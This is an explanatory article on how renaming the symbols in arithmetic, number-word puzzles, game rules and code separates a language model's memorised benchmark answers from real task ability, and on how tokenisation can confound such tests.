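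Limiting the model's working makes translation harder, because translation adds a look-up for every symbol the model reads or writes. Adding two twenty-digit numbers takes about 60 look-ups. But direct computation in letters also takes several steps, so a low score under a tight limit isn't enough to tell which method the model was attempting. Asking for only the final answer doesn't necessarily limit the working. Two of the four prompts that O'Brien and colleagues tried asked for this, and GPT-5's scores barely varied with the prompt. But GPT-5 was running in its default mode, in which it reasons before it replies.

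The experimenter can instead leave out the table of values. Yan and colleagues' prompt for letters listed the sum of every pair of symbols, described column addition and gave two solved sums, without mentioning what any letter stood for. A model could follow these instructions entirely in letters, but it could also work out the missing values. In the letters used here, q + q = q means that q is zero. Every two-letter entry in the addition table starts with v, so v is one. Then v + v gives the letter for two, and adding v repeatedly gives the rest. Leaving out the table of values makes translating the letters into digits more laborious but can't rule it out.

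A model that can translate symbols may still not do so when it would help. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Thai and Devanagari. These are natural renamings, since each script has its own ten digits. When asked to convert numerals into ordinary digits, four large models did so correctly 77% to 92% of the time on average. Yet their arithmetic scores fell by about 66% to 87% when the digits of the problems changed script and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. Naming the script made no noticeable difference. A prompt in a matching language together with a table of the digits helped most.

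We would expect this pattern if the models could add reliably only in ordinary digits and the table led them to translate first, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that. In a statistical analysis of three of the models, the table's benefit offset less than half the penalty for even the easiest script.

### Symbols whose meaning changes every time

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to compute with symbols that have no fixed meaning. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about finite groups. A finite group is a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that meets certain conditions; adding hours on a clock face is an example. Each training sequence contained 200 facts in an alphabet of 16 symbols. The symbols were randomly given new meanings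 in every sequence, so a model could learn nothing lasting about any one of them.

A clock with three hours shows how the problems work. The letters p, s and w stand for the hours, and ps means the result of combining p with s. If the sequence contains ps = s, then p acts as zero, so pw must be w. If it also contains sp = s and ss = w, a solver can work out sw. In a group, combining s with different elements always gives different results, so sw can't be s or w and must be p. The solver doesn't need to know which hours s and w stand for. They could be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, because the facts fit either assignment.

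The trained model was almost always right, even on facts that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, in either order, and on eight-element groups that were not in its training. It was right only about 60% of the time on questions designed to be solved by chaining several facts together. Todd and colleagues then examined the network and altered its internal signals to see how its answers changed. They found mechanisms for copying earlier facts, recognising the element that acts as zero, and eliminating impossible answers, as in the example of sw.

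So transformers can learn to compute directly in new symbols. But these were small models trained only for this purpose, and the result does not establish that a commercial model works the same way on kt + rb. In the experiment's longest sequences, the model could have answered about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact. If a check uses solved examples and the test question is kt + rb, the examples should therefore contain neither kt + rb nor rb + kt.

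### Why memorised sums survive translation

A renaming check is also a weaker test of item memory when a model can translate the new symbols back into digits. As in Wu and colleagues' example of the dogs and headphones, the model can translate kt + rb into digits, recall 125 and write vmk without adding anything, so the renaming drop is zero. This is a real possibility for short sums, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and the training data could easily contain them all.

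Fresh random numbers remove the problem if they are long enough, as with the twenty-digit sums mentioned earlier. A model can still recall small facts such as 8 + 7 = 15, but anyone who adds by columns needs those. The check then measures task familiarity and added difficulty, not item memory.

To study item memory as well, the experimenter needs three sets of questions:

1. the published sums in ordinary digits;
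2. fresh sums in ordinary digits, with the same lengths and numbers of carries;
3. the fresh sums in letters.

The difference between the first two scores estimates how much item memory contributes. The difference between the last two reflects both task familiarity and any difficulty the letters add.

MatheMagic's exchanged digits suggest another solution. The usual renaming hides the published sum behind new symbols, and a model can recover it by translating. O'Brien and colleagues instead keep the published sum and change what its digits mean. With the shifted digits, a model would see 27 + 62 exactly as published, but the digits would now stand for 16 + 51. That sum is 67, so the correct answer, written in the shifted digits, is 78. Translating gives the model a different sum, one it is unlikely to have memorised if the numbers are long. A model that recalls the published answer will give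 89, the habit answer, so item memory lowers the score rather than raising it.

### Replacing number words

The same issues arise when the symbols are words. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) uses ten number-system puzzles from linguistics olympiads, contests in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. English "twenty-three" means 20 + 3 but has no word for "plus", and other languages leave multiplication or subtraction unstated in the same way. The solver has to infer both the values of the words and the unstated operations.

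To keep models from relying on knowledge of the languages, the researchers replaced each meaningful part of a number word. One version used single letters separated by spaces, and the other used invented words such as "masaad", assembled from random short tokens and changed for every run. The researchers either left the operations hidden or marked them with ordinary signs such as + and ×, or with unfamiliar signs or words.

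The reasoning model o1-mini solved essentially every problem when the operations had ordinary signs. When the operations were hidden, it often failed, and marking them with unfamiliar signs did not reliably help. The model had trouble working out that an operation was there at all. The new number words were not the main obstacle, since they were equally unfamiliar in every condition.

A separate experiment used simpler puzzles in bases 4 to 19, leaving out 10, with letters or random tokens as digits. Out of 30 puzzles, GPT-3.5 solved 14, GPT-4 solved 28, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them. These scores may not show that the models understood the bases. In a related puzzle in the paper, A B is 51, A C is 57 and D B is 41, and the solver must find D C. Replacing B with C adds six, so the answer is 47, whatever the base. Base puzzles of the same form could be solved the same way, without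 any knowledge of bases.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also gave o1-mini hints. When the operations were hidden, naming the original language helped more than explaining that number words can contain unspoken addition or multiplication. The renaming had removed the words, but the model could apparently still recall how that language builds its numbers. A renamed puzzle should therefore not name its source.

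Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, avoided real languages by inventing six number systems. The models they tested saw the names of a few dozen numbers, including 1 to 30, and had to name 500 others below one million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the systems. This result supersedes Bhattacharya and colleagues' conclusion that inferring such rules from examples remained an open challenge for reasoning models.

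Opus 4.8's apparent errors in the other two systems came from a fault in the answer key. The rule was supposed to put the word for "one" before "thousand" and all other multipliers after it. By mistake, the program treated every multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 163, as if it were 1. The examples for 100,000 and 200,000, which might have revealed this pattern, were also missing. The model had inferred the rule that Li and Sproat intended, so its answers did not match the key.

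## Choosing the new symbols

The letters and shifted digits showed that the choice of symbols can change a model's score even when the steps stay the same. Experimenters have more choice in a program, a game or a specification, where almost any string can serve as a name. The table shows the four usual kinds of replacement for the name "door" in a microwave oven's specification.

| Kind | "door" becomes | What it removes | What it adds |
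|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | "Kx7fQ" | The helpful meaning | An unfamiliar string, often several tokens long |
| Neutral placeholder | "term1" | The helpful meaning | A close resemblance to "term2", "term3" and the rest |
| Unrelated word | "lantern" | The helpful meaning | A wrong meaning with no bearing on the task |
| Misleading word | "radiation", while "radiation" becomes "door" | The helpful meaning | A wrong meaning that fits the task and points to a wrong answer |

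All four remove the same thing, so they should weaken memory to a similar degree. They differ in what they add, and any points lost because of the addition count toward *C*, the losses unrelated to memory. When the new symbols are familiar words, the score may therefore drop because their old meanings interfere, even if the model remembered nothing about the original.

### Words that form a sentence

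Words that are harmless individually can mislead a model when they form a sentence. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave models a table that assigned a new symbol to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, followed by a sum in those symbols. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", where "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. A model that adds should reply 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, while a model that answers the question will reply "Paris".

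The researchers used five sums, with three to five digits per number. No digit occurs twice in any sum, so a sentence without repeated words can encode each one. They wrote each sum in five ways and gave each prompt to four models ten times. Each score below is the percentage of all 50 answers that gave the correct sum.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letter strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
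| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words that form a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words that request a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words that ask for a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Only the two reasoning models, o1 and r1, ever answered the sentence instead of the sum. When the sums looked like one-word questions, o1 did this 6% of the time and r1 10%, and r1 gave no clear answer to either the sum or the question another 16% of the time. Most errors, though, were wrong answers to the sum. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but got 60% wrong in this condition, and r1 was right on only 54% of the sums it attempted, compared with 94% for v3 and 100% for o1.

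Loss of recall can't explain these drops in score, because every row has the same sums and only new symbols. Isolated random words lowered two models' scores by four and six points compared with letter strings, and neither difference was statistically significant. The large drops came when the words formed a request.

Part of that loss may occur because "Answer in one word" is also an instruction, and a model that obeys it won't write out its working. De Leeuw and colleagues accept that such phrases may test something other than symbol manipulation. They also suggest that written reasoning could make interference worse by repeating the sentence, since only the reasoning models answered the sentence itself. But o1, a reasoning model, had the best scores of the four models, and two reasoning models are too few to tell.

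The study has other limitations. Each level has only five sentences, so a single awkward one could move a score by 20 points. GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in four consecutive rows, which is surprising and may be an error in the published table. The study didn't include a version in ordinary digits, so it measures interference but not how much renaming lowers scores. In the sentence about France, the word "one" stands for 1, so that symbol kept its usual meaning.

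### Stated and unstated meanings in current models

All four of those models are old. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested newer ones on 1,244 questions whose prompts give a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. The best current models can therefore apply a stated definition almost perfectly in a short question, though a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake.

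A common word's old meaning still causes errors when the prompt doesn't define the new one. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions about the terms without defining them. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new meaning, 12.7% when it was an invented word, and 4.2% when it was a word with its usual meaning. A language model drafted the answer key, so some of these errors may be faults in the key. Still, the difference between common and invented words matters for any check that withholds the mapping and expects the model to work it out.

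Asking again does not reliably remove this kind of error. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong first answer to 229 of 761 such questions, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Taking the majority answer left 65% of the errors on redefined words, compared with 43% on words with their usual meaning. Getting the same wrong answer ten times therefore does not show that the model remembers it from training.

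The position of the definition matters too. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes experiments in which a model read a redefinition, then another sentence, then a text to complete. The redefinition strongly changed the completion, but the sentence in between could weaken or reverse that effect, depending on its content. If a check uses real words, the mapping should come directly before the task, and no other text should use those words in their old sense.

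### Renamed games

General game playing is a branch of AI in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without further preparation. The rules are written in a logical language with a few fixed keywords, and whoever writes them can choose all the other names. This makes the symbols easy to rename. The model's answers are also easy to mark, since a simulator can compute the correct position after any series of moves.

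*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games. In the renaming test, each model had to write out the exact position after five given moves. Each game had three renamed versions, which used placeholders, dictionary words and random strings of five to eight characters, respectively. The name "cell", for example, became "term12", "openvessel" or "AoinIj6". The table gives the percentage of positions that were correct in every detail, averaged over the 35 games.

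| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Dictionary words were the hardest for every model. Świechowski and colleagues attribute this to real-world meanings that conflict with the rules. They also suggest that models did better with random strings than with placeholders because "term12" and "term13" are easy to confuse, but this difference was not statistically significant for any model. Three models did significantly worse with dictionary words than with random strings, but with six comparisons per model, only the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash remains significant after a strict correction for repeated testing.

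Many of the dictionary words were actually compounds, such as "calmcompass" for "opponent", so their length and strangeness may have contributed to the errors.

Three similar games account for about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall gap between random strings and dictionary words. They are one version of Reversi and two of Othello, which is nearly the same game. On these three, the model averaged 68% with the original names, 67% with placeholders, 60% with random strings and 3% with dictionary words. The researchers used a single mapping of each kind for all the games, so one or two unlucky words could have lowered the scores on all three. Testing several mappings of the same kind would show whether the kind of symbol or the particular words caused the drop.

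Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of renaming mild and conclude that the models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose loss with random strings was not statistically significant, but not GPT-OSS 120B, which lost more than three-quarters of its score under every renaming. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, which is consistent with small errors adding up over successive moves.

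Meaningful names can also mislead a model. In a trading game called "farmers", the published rules don't say that a player who buys one commodity loses any other kind they hold, though common sense suggests it. The Gemini models acted as if this rule were there, and so gave positions that the written rules do not allow. In such a game, renaming could raise the score by removing the cue that prompted the mistake.

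### People and small models reading code

A program runs the same way whatever its variables are called, so code should be a good place to separate names from logic. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) first measured how much names matter to people by asking 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student answered 12 questions and saw only one version of any function.

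The students scored 40.5% with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each version received only about 120 answers, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. However, the students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on the altered versions, some of which had rearranged control flow. The researchers compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a printed word when the word spells a different colour.

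To make the misleading names, the researchers drew real names at random from a large collection of code, using names from a single subject within each function. A function called "fibfib", which computes a number series, became "smoothArea", and its input "n" became "_lastNSecs". These names suggest the wrong subject but rarely point to a particular wrong output. In all the other versions, including the original, the function had the neutral name "myFunct". The original version therefore lacked its most informative name, which probably made the students' drop smaller.

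Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small language models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Only two, both reasoning models, did well enough for a drop to mean much. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Uninformative names barely changed the two models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 10 to 12 points. A test that used only misleading names would have exaggerated how much the models depended on the original ones.

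With misleading names, DeepSeek's score fell by 20 points in JavaScript but only 5 in Python. Each language had ten functions, so a few with especially confusing names could account for much of that difference.

The same paper tests whether misleading names lead models to make confident errors. It measures confidence by the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and counts an error as confident when that average was at least one standard deviation above normal for that model and prompt. On a second set of 50 programs, the researchers also measured how much the new names differed in meaning from the old ones, and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on the names.

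| Answers with misleading names | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures low | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Names far from the originals | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Uncertainty concentrated on names | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| Both measures high | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that misleading names trigger confident errors only when both conditions hold. The evidence is thin, because the last row has 8 confident errors in 80 answers and the first has 10 in 202. When they compared wrong answers under misleading and uninformative names, confidence had fallen on 26 programs and risen on 24. The models trained for coding tended to become less confident in their wrong answers, whereas two of the three reasoning models tended to become more confident. High confidence is therefore a poor sign of interference. It is more reliable to work out the habit answer beforehand, as with shifted digits.

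### Large models that lose the names

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested four much larger models. On one task, summarising what a program was for, the models did much worse once the names were removed. On ClassEval, a collection of realistic Python classes, GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Given a Minesweeper game without its names, it described updates to a grid and never identified the game. These results are weak evidence about memory, because the names were a large part of the evidence for what the program was for, and a human reader would lose that evidence too.

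The other task was to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. The researchers used 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Besides placeholders, they tried strings of characters that look nearly alike, words from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that implied the wrong behaviour, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds. The table shows the four models' average scores, in percent, for a single attempt.

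| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 |
| Placeholders | 81 | 83 |
| Look-alike strings | 76 | 76 |
| Words from another field | 83 | 81 |
| Misleading names | 81 | 87 |

Every renaming lowered scores. Misleading names lowered them least on LiveCodeBench, and look-alike strings lowered them most on both collections. A model that traces a program step by step can ignore a misleading name, but it still has to tell variables apart. Most original names in LiveCodeBench are only about two characters long and mean very little, so losing that meaning is unlikely to explain a 14-point fall.

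Another experiment tested directly whether models remembered specific test items. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that should produce different outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 2 times with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Familiar names apparently helped these two models recall answers from training. The effect was slight or absent in the other models.

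These counts also show why the size of a score drop is a poor measure of lost memory. Look-alike strings lowered GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score by 14.2 points and misleading names lowered it by only 0.6, yet the old output appeared less often with the misleading names. The counts are small, but if a larger drop meant more lost memory, we would expect the old output to appear less often with the look-alike strings.

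### Which symbols to use

The best choice depends on what the experimenter wants to find out.

- To measure how much a score depends on meaningful names, use random strings. Make them short and clearly different from one another, because look-alikes add a difficulty of their own.
- If people will have to read the renamed task or the model's working, placeholders are more convenient. Assign their numbers at random, so that related names don't get neighbouring numbers, and avoid them in tasks that involve arithmetic.
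- To test whether a model follows stated rules against its habits, use misleading words. Exchange two names with the same role, so that a habitual reading leads to a definite wrong answer, and count how often the model gives it.
- To measure interference, compare unrelated words with random strings. Leave out number words and words from the task's own subject, and check that the symbols don't accidentally form a phrase.
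- To look for item memory in code, keep the published program, change its input and count the old outputs, with both the original names and new ones.

Testing at least two kinds of new symbols is useful whatever the purpose. Suppose that random strings lower the score by (*M* − *M′*) + *C*<sub>r</sub> and unrelated words lower it by (*M* − *M′*) + *C*<sub>w</sub>. Subtracting the first drop from the second cancels the contribution of memory and leaves *C*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>r</sub>, the extra drop caused by the words. In the game study, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 points with random strings and 21 with dictionary words, so about 12 of the 21 points came from using words instead of random strings.

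The smaller drop is also more informative about memory. As long as renaming does not make the task easier, memory and familiar names contributed at most as many points as the score dropped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that limit is about 9 points, but it would have been 21 if the experimenter had tested only the dictionary words.

Both calculations assume that the two kinds of symbols hide the original equally well, but GPT-4o's old outputs suggest this is only roughly true. The calculations also don't remove any difficulty that the two kinds share. GPT-OSS 120B lost 31 points with random strings and 37 with dictionary words, so most of its loss did not come from the meanings of the new words. The loss could come from being less able to use memory or from the general difficulty of working with unfamiliar names. In formal specifications, a third version with new but meaningful names can help separate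 these causes. In planning, researchers have compared deceptive names with random ones. Each kind of symbol should also have several independent mappings, as in Yan and colleagues' ten sets of letters, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unlucky word choices.

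## Keeping tokenisation comparable

Language models process text as tokens, so two versions of a task can match symbol for symbol but differ in how many tokens they contain and where the text is split. Any points lost for this reason belong in *C*. Experimenters can prevent much of this loss by running the new symbols through the model's tokeniser before testing.

### How a tokeniser cuts text

Most tokenisers use byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains. A program starts with a list of single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of writing and adds that pair to the list as a new token. It repeats this, counting the new token too, until the list reaches a chosen size. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and later merges build whole common words. To split a new text, the tokeniser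 applies the same merges in the same order.

Newer tokenisers first split the text by a fixed rule, and no merge can cross a split. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* gives the rule for Llama 3. It can group a run of letters with one space or punctuation mark in front of it, but it never does this for a run of digits. It splits digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left.

The table gives real token counts for o200k_base, GPT-4o's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The number example comes from Reddy and colleagues, the emoji example from the test files of the open-source tokeniser splintr, and the rest from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022).

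| Text | Tokens | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| "great" after a space | 1 | The whole word with its space |
| 922 | 1 | The whole number |
| "tiktoken", an invented name | 3 | "t", "ikt", "oken" |
| 誕, a character in the Japanese word for birthday | 2 | Two fragments of its three-byte code |
| A globe emoji after a space | 2 | The space with part of the emoji's code, then the rest |

The tokeniser's merges don't follow the division a reader would make in the invented name, between "tik" and "token". Random strings usually split into more tokens. For example, Llama 3's tokeniser separates letters from digits, so "Kx7fQ" takes at least three. The first fragment of the Japanese character also begins the codes of other characters, so the model has to combine both fragments to identify it.

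### How the cut can lower a score

The most obvious problem is length, because a name that goes from one token to four gives the model more to read and write, and more chances to make a mistake. But length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), small transformers learned to halve even numbers and turn each odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1, with one token per digit. Numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8, but the models needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8, because difficulty depended on how far a carry could travel.

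Rare tokens are another problem. A symbol that takes only one token can still be so rare that the model can't copy it, let alone calculate with it. Willison's (2026) notes on tokenisers include a 2023 example in which GPT-4 could not repeat the string "davidjl" when it followed a space, and returned "jndl" or "jspb" instead. The string had its own token, probably because a prolific Reddit user's name appeared often in the text used to build the tokeniser.

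New symbols can also merge with their neighbours. In the letter mapping used earlier, 89 becomes "th" and 40 becomes "xq". The pair "th" is one of the most common in English and almost certainly a single token, while "xq" is probably two, so two numbers of the same length probably become different numbers of tokens. If the sum is written without spaces, as kt+rb, Llama 3's rule puts the plus sign in the same piece as "rb", where it may merge with the "r". In 58+67, the plus sign is always a separate token.

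Finally, longer symbols make an answer more likely to reach its length limit. Suppose half the tokens in a model's working are names, and renaming turns each name from one token into four. Working that took 5,000 tokens now takes 2,500 + 4 × 2,500 = 12,500, so a limit of 10,000 cuts it off before the answer. This happened with some of the renamed TLA+ tasks, and Reddy and colleagues found that small models given unfamiliar numerals often used up their limit without answering.

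### Commas in long sums

Singh and Strouse provide the clearest demonstration that the cut alone can change a score, although their models date from 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits each, after eight solved examples. The tokeniser for both models cuts numbers into threes from the left. Commas force it to cut from the right instead:

| | Without commas | With commas |
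|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Answer | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

With commas, the last token of the answer depends only on the last tokens of the two numbers being added. Without commas, the answer's tokens cover different columns from the tokens of the two numbers, because the answer has one more digit. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

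The commas might have helped for other reasons, and Singh and Strouse tested several:

- **Familiar formatting.** People often write large numbers with commas. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, and hardly anyone writes 8#302#080.
- **Extra tokens.** Commas lengthen the text, which gives the model more computation before it finishes the answer. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups added just as many tokens and did not help. Neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.
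- **The format of the answer.** Asking only for an answer grouped from the right brought much less improvement than having the model first rewrite the whole problem that way.

The errors support the same explanation. On a larger set of sums, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right without commas when the answer had more digits than either number. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. Accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of carries, which usually makes a sum hard for people.

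This experiment renamed no symbols and changed no sums, so 22 points of GPT-3.5's score depended on where the tokeniser split the text. A renaming that moved those splits could lower a score by as much without stopping the model from recalling anything it had memorised.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, confirmed the effect without adding separators. They left the text unchanged and directly changed how it was split into tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Grouping digits from the right raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

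### What newer tokenisers do

Tokenisers now treat numbers in three main ways, which matter for any test that permutes digits.

| Treatment of long numbers | Examples | Does permuting digits keep the token count? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-5, Llama 3 | Yes |
| One token per digit | Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral | Yes |
| Ordinary merges, with no rule for numbers | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | Not always |

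The entries for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral come from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), which inspected their published files. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. In the last row, how a number is split depends on which numbers were common in the text used to build the tokeniser. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives an example in which 127 is one token and 677 is two, so replacing one with the other would change the token count.

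Grouping digits from the left still affected GPT-5. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added numbers significantly more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Willison reports an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 returned identical token counts on 31 test texts, so the tokeniser has probably stayed the same. GPT-6 may still not make the same errors, since the effect weakened in one 2023 version of GPT-4 and strengthened again in GPT-4 Turbo.

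Giving each digit its own token avoids misaligned groups of digits and may help a model learn arithmetic. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same data with five ways of tokenising numbers. On three-digit problems, the model with single-digit tokens scored 26%, while the model whose tokeniser grouped digits from the left scored 7%. But among the large models that Bie and colleagues tested, those with single-digit tokens made more alignment errors overall. If renaming symbols lowers accuracy more for GPT-5 than for Gemini, or the reverse, the difference may therefore come partly from their tokenisers.

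Anthropic doesn't publish the tokeniser for its recent Claude models, but it offers a service that counts tokens. An experimenter can add a symbol to a fixed sentence and see how much the count rises. Bie and colleagues used this method on Gemini 2.5, where a number with *d* digits added *d* tokens. The check needs repeating for each new model because the tokeniser may change. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new one, and Willison found that one long text took 46% more tokens than with Opus 4.6.

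### Numerals in other scripts and formats

Writing numbers in scripts such as Thai and Devanagari changes the tokens as well as the symbols. Reddy and colleagues found large drops in arithmetic accuracy with such numerals and tried to separate the two effects statistically. They modelled the odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Each extra token per digit multiplied the odds by about 0.82. The script itself had a much larger effect, which they call a "script tax". After adjusting for token counts, Perso-Arabic numerals multiplied the odds by about 0.28 and Tamil numerals by about 0.03, compared with ordinary digits.

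Token counts explain only a small part of the loss. Even three extra tokens per digit would leave about 55% of the original odds, which is a smaller penalty than that of any script in the analysis. The rest may reflect how rarely these numerals appear in training. In samples from four large collections of training text, 72.4% of digits were ordinary ones, 12.2% were Perso-Arabic and 0.1% were Tamil. But rare digits also have rare tokens, and the analysis only counted tokens, so some of the script tax may come from tokenisation. The analysis also left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts because their scores were too low.

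The Chinese results need separate treatment because the sample prompts write numbers with signs for hundred, thousand and ten thousand, as in "three hundred and eighty-two ten-thousands", instead of renaming them digit for digit. Performance fell most with this notation.

A second experiment kept the ordinary digits and changed the punctuation. Much of Europe writes 922.436,38 for what Americans write as 922,436.38. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits both into the same tokens, except that the comma and full stop are swapped. Yet when models had to answer in the format of the question, the European format was the hardest of the six tested. The next hardest used a thin space to group the digits, as in France. A thin space takes one token in GPT-4o, two in Olmo 3 and three in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Swapping two familiar marks therefore made the task harder than introducing an unfamiliar one did, even where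 the unfamiliar one took more tokens.

Two solved examples raised scores by 20% to 60%, far more than a sentence naming the marks did. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic once they had seen the format in use. Ambiguity was also part of the problem, because without a stated convention 4.359 could mean either 4,359 or a little over four.

### How well models tolerate unusual cuts

Outside arithmetic, splitting text into unusual tokens often lowers a model's scores less than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues tested three small models on 20 benchmarks, giving them the original text with words split at random or with one token per character. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

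| Model | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that scored higher on normally tokenised text also kept more of their score when the text was split into unusual tokens. This tolerance appeared during instruction tuning. Models with only pretraining understood some of the unusually split text but replied in misspelled nonsense.

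Results in English don't fully carry over to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Cutting text into tokens at random lowered scores by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words already took more tokens. This matters for language puzzles, where the renamed words may resemble no language the tokeniser was built on.

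For a small model, then, longer token sequences could account for all of a five- or ten-point drop from renaming, but probably not a fifty-point drop. A model that reads "great" one letter at a time can still recognise the word, but "Kx7fQ" contains no familiar word to recognise. These experiments therefore measure the effect of splitting familiar words, but not the effect of replacing them with unfamiliar ones.

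The same characters can also have different tokens in different places. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the main words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words. In over 11,000 trials, the models sometimes made a "phantom edit", returning the same word in different tokens. In a separate test of Gemma 3 4B, in 72% of phantom edits the model swapped a single token for another, and most of these pairs were the same word with and without a space in front.

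Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a change of tokens for a change of word, but the scores don't establish this. A model that simply dropped the brackets and copied the word would also change its token, because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it and the same word in running text does. When the researchers blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% and most models replaced more words correctly. But blocking a token also prevents the model from copying the word, so it would help under either explanation.

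When symbols are renamed, the token for "lantern" at the start of a line in the mapping table may differ from its token in a sentence containing "the lantern". The model usually handles this difference for common words, but a random string may break into different pieces in each place. Solved examples and the table should therefore show each symbol in the same surroundings as the task does.

### Old digits or new symbols

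Permuting existing digits solves most of these problems. If the tokeniser has a rule for splitting numbers, permuted digits produce the same number of tokens as ordinary ones, split in the same places and drawn from the same set. But the digits' old values interfere, as happened with the comma and full stop. New symbols such as letters avoid most of that interference but change the tokens. No single mapping removes both problems, so it helps to test both kinds.

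Permuting digits also makes the task harder when one token holds three digits. The mapping table gives a new value for each digit, but the model receives 369 as one token, so it first has to work out which digits the token contains. With one token per digit, it can look each one up directly.

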